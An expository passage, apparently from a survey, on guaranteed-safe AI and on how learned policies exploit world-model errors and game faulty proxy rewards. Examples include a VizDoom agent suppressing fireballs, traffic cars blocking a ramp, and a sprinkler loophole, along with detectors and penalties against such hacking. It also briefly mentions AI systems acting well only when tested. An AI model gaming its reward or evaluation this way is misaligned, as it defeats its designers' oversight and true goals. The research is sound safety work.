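A proof can't remove dynamics error. If forklifts damage the robot on 5% of real attempts, the proof is still valid, but its premise is false. A proof can't remove evaluation error either. A specification that mentions only damage to the robot could be satisfied even if forklift drivers swerved into the shelves to avoid the robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much model errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real world. It may also depend on the policy, because the search for a policy can lead to model exploitation. One reader of the 2022 plan similarly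 said that whatever finds the policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem.

The formula also shows why the plan limits how long a policy may run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of its term unless it passes a new check. A policy is easier to verify over a shorter term, but the specification then has to cover harms that appear after the term ends. Otherwise a robot could pass verification for a ten-minute term and still leave a pallet where it will fall on someone an hour later.

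Dalrymple argued in 2022 that if one of the plan's assumptions failed, people would notice before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing when the checker can't find a proof, but less so when the world model is wrong, because the proof would look no different from one in an accurate model.

### Why supporters prefer proofs to tests

Supporters of the plan point out that testing often misses serious faults. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. An AI system might also behave well only because it recognises it is being tested. A model checker examines the policy itself over every situation in the model, so a policy can't pass by behaving well on a few chosen inputs.

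The second advantage is that outsiders can inspect the assumptions. A regulator could dispute the 0.9% in the forklift model, or argue that a 1% limit is too generous, without understanding the neural network that steers the robot. Rivals who don't trust each other could check the same certificate. Once a model and a specification exist, developers can reuse them for new AI systems, which reduces the work each check takes.

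Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports explicit models, but it supports formal proof less strongly, since bridge engineers also rely on tests, inspections and generous safety margins.

### The world model as an unproved premise

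In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal methods to show that the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

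*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues in reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. In the forklift example, engineers might put the probability of damage between 0.4% and 0.9% per attempt, and the checker would use 0.9%. The proof then holds as long as the true probability is in that range.

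This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but if the engineers widen the range to 2% to be safe, no policy that crosses the lane can pass. The model has to be broad enough to include reality but narrow enough that some useful policy can pass. The same reader of the 2022 plan thought that much of the difficulty lay in meeting both requirements, and that a toy example should be able to show whether this is possible. By the reader's account, Dalrymple agreed and planned to produce one.

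Supporters also propose a monitor that compares the real world with the model's predictions while the system runs, and hands control to a simple backup if they diverge. In one design, a checker approves each action only if the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards, so a proof has to cover only a few steps. This approach suits machines with a safe state to return to, such as a warehouse robot that can stop. It offers less protection against harms that build up slowly or that no sensor records, and the proof about the backup still depends on a model.

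Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But nobody might be able to read that AI's model. A safety proof also has to account for every possible course of events, while a dangerous plan needs only one that works.

### Specifying harm and modelling people

Critics and supporters agree that harm is hard to define. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph in a misleading context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that measures of harm are vulnerable to reward hacking.

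Dalrymple's answer in 2022 was to specify a cautious set of conditions instead of a full account of human values. These conditions would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum for everyone, much as laws mark certain acts as definitely wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. The answer is stronger for narrower harms. It is reasonable to try to specify that a robot never enters an occupied aisle, but probably not that it never makes anyone's job worse.

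Modelling people is the hardest part of many of the uses supporters have in mind. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require a model of the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One reader replied that a useful proof could be much narrower, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. This wouldn't require a model of the body, but the synthesiser might still be able to make a new virus. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both the narrow version and a broader one that limits the risk of harmful applications in general, and Dickson's objection applies fully to the broader one.

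Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model of human behaviour that lists what people might do without giving probabilities, and a proof that covers everything on the list. This could work for forklift drivers, whose vehicles have a top speed and a limited turning circle, but a whole society has no such limits. If the list included everything that voters, investors or armies might do in response to an AI system, almost no policy would pass verification.

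### Safeguarded AI in 2026 and the systems verified so far

ARIA's programme originally set out to test the whole plan in three parts. The first would build the modelling and proof tools, the second would train policies that the tools could certify, and the third would apply them in areas such as electricity grids. The second part was meant to produce, in simulation, a learned controller that had proven safety limits and outperformed uncertified controllers. The third part began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

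ARIA stopped the training part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities that a specialised team would have developed. Nora Ammann has replaced him as director, and he remains an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for training to the tools. She says the plan also changed because a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind such checks has become less likely.

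ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead. The existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end. One of them has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

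Software is easier to prove things about because the code already describes exactly most of what matters. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs about code hold up in practice, but much weaker evidence for proofs that depend on a model of traffic or a power grid.

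Learned policies with guarantees have mostly controlled very small systems. Turan and colleagues point to RASM, an algorithm designed for problems such as balancing a pendulum and avoiding collisions. A pendulum's state is just two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing, whereas even a small camera image has thousands. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods that verify a policy during training still have at least one of three limitations: they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known equations of motion, or don't scale to large environments.

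A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of world models that fit the recorded data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably better in every model. Delgrange reports that the method needs a lot of data and works mainly when the states fit in a table. Recent theory extends it to neural networks, but no practical algorithm yet uses the learned model to choose actions.

Delgrange proposes that a world model should also record how reliable it is in each region, to show where a checker's proofs apply. In one example, a delivery robot trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it, so the model predicts that the shortcut is safe. The checker would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had collected more data. The proposal is a research agenda and not yet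 a working system.

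## Experiments with learned models of games and control tasks

A proof about a policy is only as reliable as the world model it uses, and learned models always contain errors. The harm from these errors is easy to measure in video games and physics simulators, because a policy trained in a learned copy of the program can then run in the original under the same scoring rule. Any gap between the two scores comes from errors in the learned dynamics. Runs take few resources, so researchers can repeat them until chance hardly affects the result.

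### Fireballs in VizDoom

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their policy to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room in VizDoom, a research version of Doom. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750. Their world model assigns probabilities to several possible next frames and samples one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes it pick unlikely frames more often, while at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one.

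The researchers trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the actual game. The table gives the mean and spread of the scores.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
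| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policy with the highest simulated score did worst in the game. It was trained at a temperature of 0.10, where the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the player does. In the usual formula, the temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, that chance falls to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.10 and rises to 13% at τ = 1.15. Training without fireballs doesn't reward dodging, so the policy does about as well as random play. This is dynamics error but hardly model exploitation, because every policy gets the same inflated score.

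In their early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw the policy exploit the world model. It could move so that monsters didn't fire, and it could make a fireball vanish while it was forming. Its inputs included the world model's internal memory, an advantage no player of the actual game has, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

Extra randomness makes such tricks unreliable, because a trick that depends on one precise series of predictions fails when the next frame can turn out several ways, while dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the policy scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the two scores almost matched, but the policy survived 339 fewer steps in the game than the one trained at 1.15, because the model had become too difficult to learn much in. A small gap between simulated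 and real scores therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good for training.

Much of the other evidence about exploits is anecdotal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Collections like this show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often, because researchers mostly remember and pass on the surprising cases.

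### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

The VizDoom task takes place in one room, and a policy with 1,088 parameters can solve it. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings, then ran it in the game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory.

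Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Seven successes in 1,000 episodes are consistent with a true diamond rate of about 0.3% to 1.4%.

For comparison, the researchers trained Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on about 100 times as much data, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got much further.

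Reinforcement learning in the world model explains only part of the difference between 11% and 29%. Dreamer 4's policy also builds on a network that had learned to predict Minecraft video, and this network was a better starting point for imitation than Gemma 3. The fairer comparison is with Dreamer 4's own policy before reinforcement learning. Training in the model raised the success rate at all four milestones compared and made the policy reach them sooner. The gains were larger for harder milestones. So any errors the policy exploited in the model didn't outweigh what it learned there. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the accuracy of the model and how much to the penalty that kept the policy close to human play.

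Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier model, the large version of Oasis, the player completed 5. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate a large structure that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's main remaining faults were that its memory was short and inventory items sometimes changed into something else.

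This is good evidence that the model predicts ordinary play well, but weaker evidence that it would stay accurate when a reinforcement learner trains in it, because the player was trying to build a wall, not searching for the model's mistakes. A reinforcement learner makes far more attempts and repeats whatever raises its score.

The model also needed surprisingly few recorded actions. The researchers trained a version on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours. On one measure of image similarity, its predictions responded to actions as accurately as those of a model trained with every action. On another, they achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions brings. This matters for uses such as robotics, where video with recorded motor commands is much harder to find than video alone. But the test compared 16 predicted frames with real ones,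 which doesn't establish that a policy trained on these predictions would do as well as one trained on those of the model with every action.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Dreamer 4 stays near the recordings by imitating people. Another approach lets the policy leave the recordings but makes it pay for relying on uncertain predictions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r with

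r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the warehouse, the faulty model scored the fast route at 0.9 and the slow one at 0.6. If the team has few recordings of the fast route, u should be high there, and any penalty above 0.3 makes the robot choose the slow route.

Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised value in the model is never higher than its real value, provided that u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and λ is large enough. Training on the penalised reward then raises a guaranteed minimum for the policy's real value. But the λ in the proof can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is 0.99 × 1/(1 − 0.99) = 99, so a prediction that puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states is penalised by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward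 for a step.

In practice nobody knows the true error, so MOPO uses the model's predicted variance as an imperfect substitute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that u should measure uncertainty from lack of data, not randomness in the environment. If a model correctly predicts that a coin will land heads half the time, its prediction has a high variance but no error. The penalty also fails when a model's prediction is wrong but has a low variance.

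MOPO still did better than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard set of control tasks with recorded data, and on two tasks where the data came from a robot doing something else. Some of this improvement came from using a model at all, since the same algorithm without the penalty had already beaten a standard method that doesn't use a model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

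MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, instead stops the rollout if the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty is more flexible, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The cut-off is stricter, which may be better if one bad step can wreck the machine. Both methods make the policy give up some good options along with the bad ones.

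### The edge-of-reach problem

Experiments in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggest that these penalties do more than guard against model errors. The researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduced the penalties to zero, and kept everything else the same. The policies failed completely on most tasks, although a perfect model should have made the penalties unnecessary if they only guarded against model errors.

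The cause was the short rollouts. To stop errors from building up, these methods start each rollout from a recorded state and end it after a few steps. Rollouts can then reach some states only on the last step, whatever the policy does. The learner never tries an action from these "edge-of-reach" states, so it never corrects their estimated values, but it still uses those values to update earlier states.

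Suppose a robot moves at most 1 metre per step along a corridor, the recordings end at 10 metres, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only at the end of a rollout. If the untrained value network happens to output 50 for that spot, and there are no rewards along the way, training pushes the value at 14 metres towards 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The value at 10 metres becomes about 47.5. The robot learns to head for 15 metres, although there is nothing there.

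With a neural network, the error can also compound, because raising the values of nearby states can raise the estimate at the edge as well. In one walking task, the value estimates became so large that model errors could have caused them only if they had inflated the predicted rewards to around 100 million per step. The predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, which is strong evidence that the failure came from the value estimates. This is an extreme case of the error that bootstrapping can cause.

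Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly worked by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recordings, where a learned model is uncertain, so penalising uncertainty also keeps the policy away from them. As models improve, the penalty shrinks and this protection disappears. Their method, RAVL, lowers uncertain value estimates directly, and it works with both learned and perfect models. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) similarly penalises action plans on which several value estimates differ, and reports good results on 24 simulated control tasks.

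Model errors can still be harmful despite this finding. Ha and Schmidhuber used no value estimates. They ran complete episodes in the model and kept the policies that survived longest, so edge-of-reach states can't explain why a score of 2,086 became 193. The finding implies only that when a policy trained on short rollouts fails, engineers should check its value estimates before they blame the world model.

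### Training the simulator against an adversary

Penalties leave the model's errors in place. If researchers can still collect data from the real environment, they can find and correct the errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri do this in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* by treating simulator training as a game between two players. One player picks the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap.

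Searching all policies for the largest gap would take too long, so the practical version uses a simpler reward. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real next states from predicted ones. A data-collecting policy then acts in the real environment and earns reward wherever the critic finds a large difference. The simulator trains on the data this policy collects, and the cycle repeats. In a test with a strong wind in a narrow passage, the first simulator predicted the wind badly because random play rarely reached it. The new policy soon spent most of its time in front of the passage, and the final simulator predicted the wind well.

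The researchers then tried five control tasks in which the starting data contained few examples of difficult moments, such as a foot hitting the ground or a joint reaching its limit. The table compares the prediction errors with those of a simulator trained in the standard way on the starting data.

| Task | Overall, standard | Overall, adversarial | Difficult states, standard | Difficult states, adversarial |
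|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The error in difficult states fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For the pendulum, the overall error rose because the simulator became less accurate in easy states. That trade-off could be worthwhile, since a policy's success may depend on a few critical moments. However, the comparison with the standard method favours the new one, because only the new method could collect extra data where the simulator was weak.

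In a second, fairer experiment, both methods collected a million steps of real experience, but the comparison method used a policy that sought ordinary reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely in each finished simulator. Policies trained in the adversarial simulator came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, while those trained in the other simulator failed on three. Since the final training was identical, the difference must come from the simulators. This is some of the best evidence that a simulator can be made safe to train in without penalties, though only for small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

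The method needs a lot of real experience. A million steps would probably be enough to train a policy directly on such simple tasks, so the main benefit is a simulator that engineers can reuse. The data-collecting policy also steers toward the states that the simulator predicts worst. This does no harm in a program, but a real robot would spend much of its time hitting its joint limits.

### Correcting the model with judgements of realism

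People can often see that a prediction is wrong without being able to demonstrate the right behaviour. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to correct a world model. An annotator sees two short rollouts and picks the more realistic one. Training then raises the probability the model gives to the transitions in the chosen rollout and lowers it for those in the other.

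Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that a robot walking into a wall passes through it and a 20% chance that the wall stops it. For single steps, the method calculates the model's preference probability for the second outcome as 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If the annotator picks that outcome, training raises this figure by increasing the model's predicted chance that the wall stops the robot.

The question annotators are asked matters a great deal. In one of the researchers' examples, a robot in a maze can reach its goal in seven steps, or in three by passing through a wall. An annotator judging task success may prefer the three-step version, while one judging realism would reject it. A reward model trained on the preference for the three-step version would encourage the policy to exploit the world model's error. The same risk applies to any method that collects opinions about generated outcomes.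 Judgments of realism can correct dynamics error and judgments of success can correct evaluation error, but answers that mix the two may make either one worse.

RENEW mostly queries states where several copies of the model disagree. The researchers trained models of mazes on 500 recorded transitions per copy, then used 1,600 labels to correct the models. The table shows the share of transitions each model predicted correctly.

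| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the questions well also preserved what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the model worse, while the same number of RENEW labels improved it.

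These results show that the method can work in principle, but the labels came from a program that compared each prediction with the true next state. Human labelers would make mistakes and miss errors too small to see. Each label also carries little information. Training models from scratch took about a million labels to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. The approach therefore makes most sense when recordings are dangerous or impossible to get.

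The experiments also measured only prediction accuracy, not how well a policy trained in the corrected model would perform. If a 10×10 maze has four moves from each square, an accuracy of 97.2% leaves about 11 of the 400 transitions wrong. A learner could exploit even a single false gap in a wall, and the exploitability theorem gives no reason to expect that the last few errors are harmless.

### When a less accurate model trains a better policy

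*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) found that a more accurate model can make a policy harder to train, whereas all of the remedies above are based on the assumption that a policy does better with a more accurate model, or at least one it can't exploit. The method in *PWM* traces how a small change in the policy would affect the simulated reward through every step of the model, then adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the reward. This is efficient when effects are gradual but works badly when they are sudden, as when a foot touches the ground, because the slope of the reward just before contact gives no information about what happens afterward.

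In the simplest example, a program chooses the angle at which to throw a ball so that it lands as far away as possible. A wall stands in the way, and the ball sticks to it on contact, so a tiny change in angle can change the distance abruptly. The researchers searched for the best angle by following the slope of the distance with respect to the angle, first with the true formula and then with two neural networks trained to imitate it.

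| Version | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True formula | 0 | 16.85 |
| Standard network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

With the true formula, the search got stuck almost at once. The smoother network had the largest error, but it blurred the jump at the wall into a slope that the search could follow.

The same pattern appeared with a simulated four-legged robot. Georgiev and colleagues trained three world models with increasing amounts of smoothing, and the models with more smoothing predicted less accurately but produced better policies. Across five simulated robots, their method also earned more reward overall than a similar method that used the true dynamics, although it struggled with the most complex robot, which had 152 controls. When they made the contacts of a one-legged robot stiffer, and so more realistic, the reward earned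 using the true dynamics fell by 48%, while the reward earned by their method barely changed.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about model error, which don't guarantee that a learner will find a good policy. A learner may find a better policy using a slightly wrong model that it can search well than using a perfect one that it can't. The result applies mainly to methods that follow gradients through the model. Dreamer 4 and World-Gymnast instead try actions and compare the results, so sudden contacts should cause them less trouble.

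Accuracy still matters. In another of the experiments, the policies improved when the researchers trained a model of the same design for longer. Smoothing is probably worth some loss of accuracy at moments of contact, but an undertrained model has no such advantage.

### What games leave out

Games and simulated robots have exact scores. In VizDoom, the objective is the number of steps survived, and Minecraft records whether the player has collected a diamond. These experiments therefore reveal a lot about dynamics error and very little about evaluation error. A policy that did well in all of them could still fail at a task where nobody has managed to define success.

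A game is also easier to model than a street or a warehouse because its rules are fixed, and the same program produces both the training recordings and the test. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and dragged the person as it drove on. They list this as model exploitation, but it may be an ordinary dynamics error, since nothing suggests the car had learned to seek out such situations. Either way, a test drawn from the same source as the training recordings would be unlikely to include such a case.

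Researchers can also use the real score to tune their methods. Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was the best temperature by running all five policies in the actual game. They would have chosen 0.10 from the simulated scores alone. A team that trains a policy from recordings because real trials are dangerous can't tune its settings this way. It would have to guess the temperature or the size of the penalty, or run the trials it wanted to avoid.

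Finally, failure in a game does no harm. Dreamer 4 found no diamonds in 993 of its 1,000 hours of play but was still a clear advance on earlier agents. A delivery robot that failed that often would not be used outside testing.

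## Experiments with faulty evaluation functions in correct simulators

Games with exact scores have little evaluation error, so researchers introduce it on purpose to study it. They train a policy on a faulty reward, called the *proxy*, and then score it with a different reward, called the *true reward*, which the policy never receives in training. Training and testing use the same simulator, so any harm from the proxy is due to evaluation error. The true reward has to be exact and quick to compute. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which applies this design to language models that write code, notes that realistic tasks often don't meet this condition because judging the results takes a lot of resources.

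### Nine proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for simulators of highway traffic, a city in a pandemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks on these proxies, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

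| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on harsh acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
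| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies did harm and the other four did not. The researchers chose the faults, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. In Riverraid, one of the harmless cases, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose.

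### The car that stops on the ramp

In the third traffic task, a ramp joins a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when close to the car in front. The policy controls the remaining cars. It sets each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of its neighbours in front and behind. The true reward penalises long commutes and harsh acceleration. The proxy keeps the acceleration penalty but replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars, which seems reasonable because faster traffic usually means shorter trips.

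Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while policies with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres per second. If they stop, the highway cars can drive at 25, and the average speed rises to 18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5. This increases the proxy reward even though the two ramp cars never arrive.

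The change was sudden, probably because there is no useful behaviour halfway between merging and staying put. A team that tested only small networks would have seen both rewards improve and had no reason to expect the failure. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from past trends isn't enough to catch reward hacking.

The true reward also fell for reasons other than network size. In traffic, letting the policy set its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information but tended to lower the true reward slightly. The proxy reward hardly changed in either case, so a team watching only the proxy would have missed the decline. In Riverraid, with the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but long training eventually did.

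### Detecting the change

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognise a harmful policy without the true reward. Each detector compared a policy with a trusted one, usually one with a small network, and scored how differently the two would act in the same situations. The researchers then measured how often a detector scored a harmful policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. The three detectors they report reached 74% to 89% on the lane-change task but 53% to 71% on the merging task, and each fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

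In the pandemic task, a detector that used the average difference in behaviour from the trusted policy scored 45%, or 60% with another measure of distance. A detector that used the range from the smallest to the largest difference scored 88%. The harmful policies may have differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, and averaging would make those differences harder to detect.

More recent work tries to predict hacking before training starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) train language models to write code in a few small runs, then fit a simulator of how hacking develops during training. For training set-ups it had not seen, the simulator predicted the median step at which detectable hacking becomes dominant with an average error of 11.3%. This partly addresses the worry about sudden shifts, but it only works for hacking that researchers can already detect. *Hack-Verifiable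 Environments* (2026) makes detection easier by building known loopholes into a task, so that a program can check with certainty whether a policy used them, though it can't detect the use of other loopholes.

### How a correlation disappears

Pan and colleagues found that designers can't rule out a bad proxy just by checking that it rises and falls with the true reward. In most of their tasks the two rewards had a clear positive correlation, even where hacking occurred.

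*Correlated Proxies* bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

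The correlation can fail because training changes which situations occur. Here is a made-up version of the merging task:

| Traffic | Average speed (m/s) | Average commute (minutes) | Share of time, human-like driving | Share of time, after training on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10 | 20 | 50% | 5% |
| Light | 20 | 10 | 49% | 5% |
| Ramp blocked | 25 | 40 | 1% | 90% |

Under human-like driving, the correlation between high speed and short commutes is 0.79, so speed looks like a good measure. Training on speed raises the average speed from 15 to 24 metres per second, but the average commute rises from about 15 minutes to 37.5, and the correlation falls to −0.77. The reward formula is unchanged, but a situation once too rare to affect the correlation now dominates it.

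### A penalty on unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* proves a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the mix of situation-action pairs has changed. Calculating it means squaring each pair's new share of time, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

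In the example, blocking the ramp brings a proxy gain of 1.76, but the subtracted term is 5.49 because a situation that took up 1% of the time now takes up 90%. Suppose another policy turns some of the heavy traffic into light traffic, so that heavy traffic takes up 30% of the time and light traffic 69%. Its proxy gain is 0.39 and the subtracted term is 0.25. The difference is positive, so the theorem guarantees that the commute is at least one minute shorter (the real saving is two minutes). A learner that maximises the proxy minus this penalty chooses the second policy over the first.

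The more common approach is to penalise changes in the probabilities of actions, as Dreamer 4 does with its behavioural prior. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the usual forms of this penalty can't guarantee an improvement. Suppose training raises the chance of an irreversible action from 1% to 2% per step. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is only 0.004 per step, but the chance of taking the action within 50 steps rises from 39% to 64%. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

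To apply the new penalty, the researchers train an extra network to tell which of the two policies a situation came from. Its output is used to estimate how much more common the situation has become, and the algorithm lowers the reward accordingly. They tested both approaches on Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy has a loophole that makes all the tomatoes appear watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best version and strength of each penalty.

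| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, hacking occurred in every task, partly because the researchers had adjusted the training to ensure it. The penalty on situations always did better than the penalty on actions, though the difference was small in traffic. It achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in traffic and diabetes, but only about 20% in the pandemic task.

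The tomato result is less impressive than it looks because the reference policy was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added. Staying close to it already gave the learner much of the right behavior.

### Choosing the strength without the true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that *Correlated Proxies* chose the strength of its penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real team wouldn't have. The wrong strength can do a lot of harm. In the paper's full results for traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of about −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty. In the diabetes task, five times the best strength gave about −113,000, well below the reference policy. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but it requires r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward.

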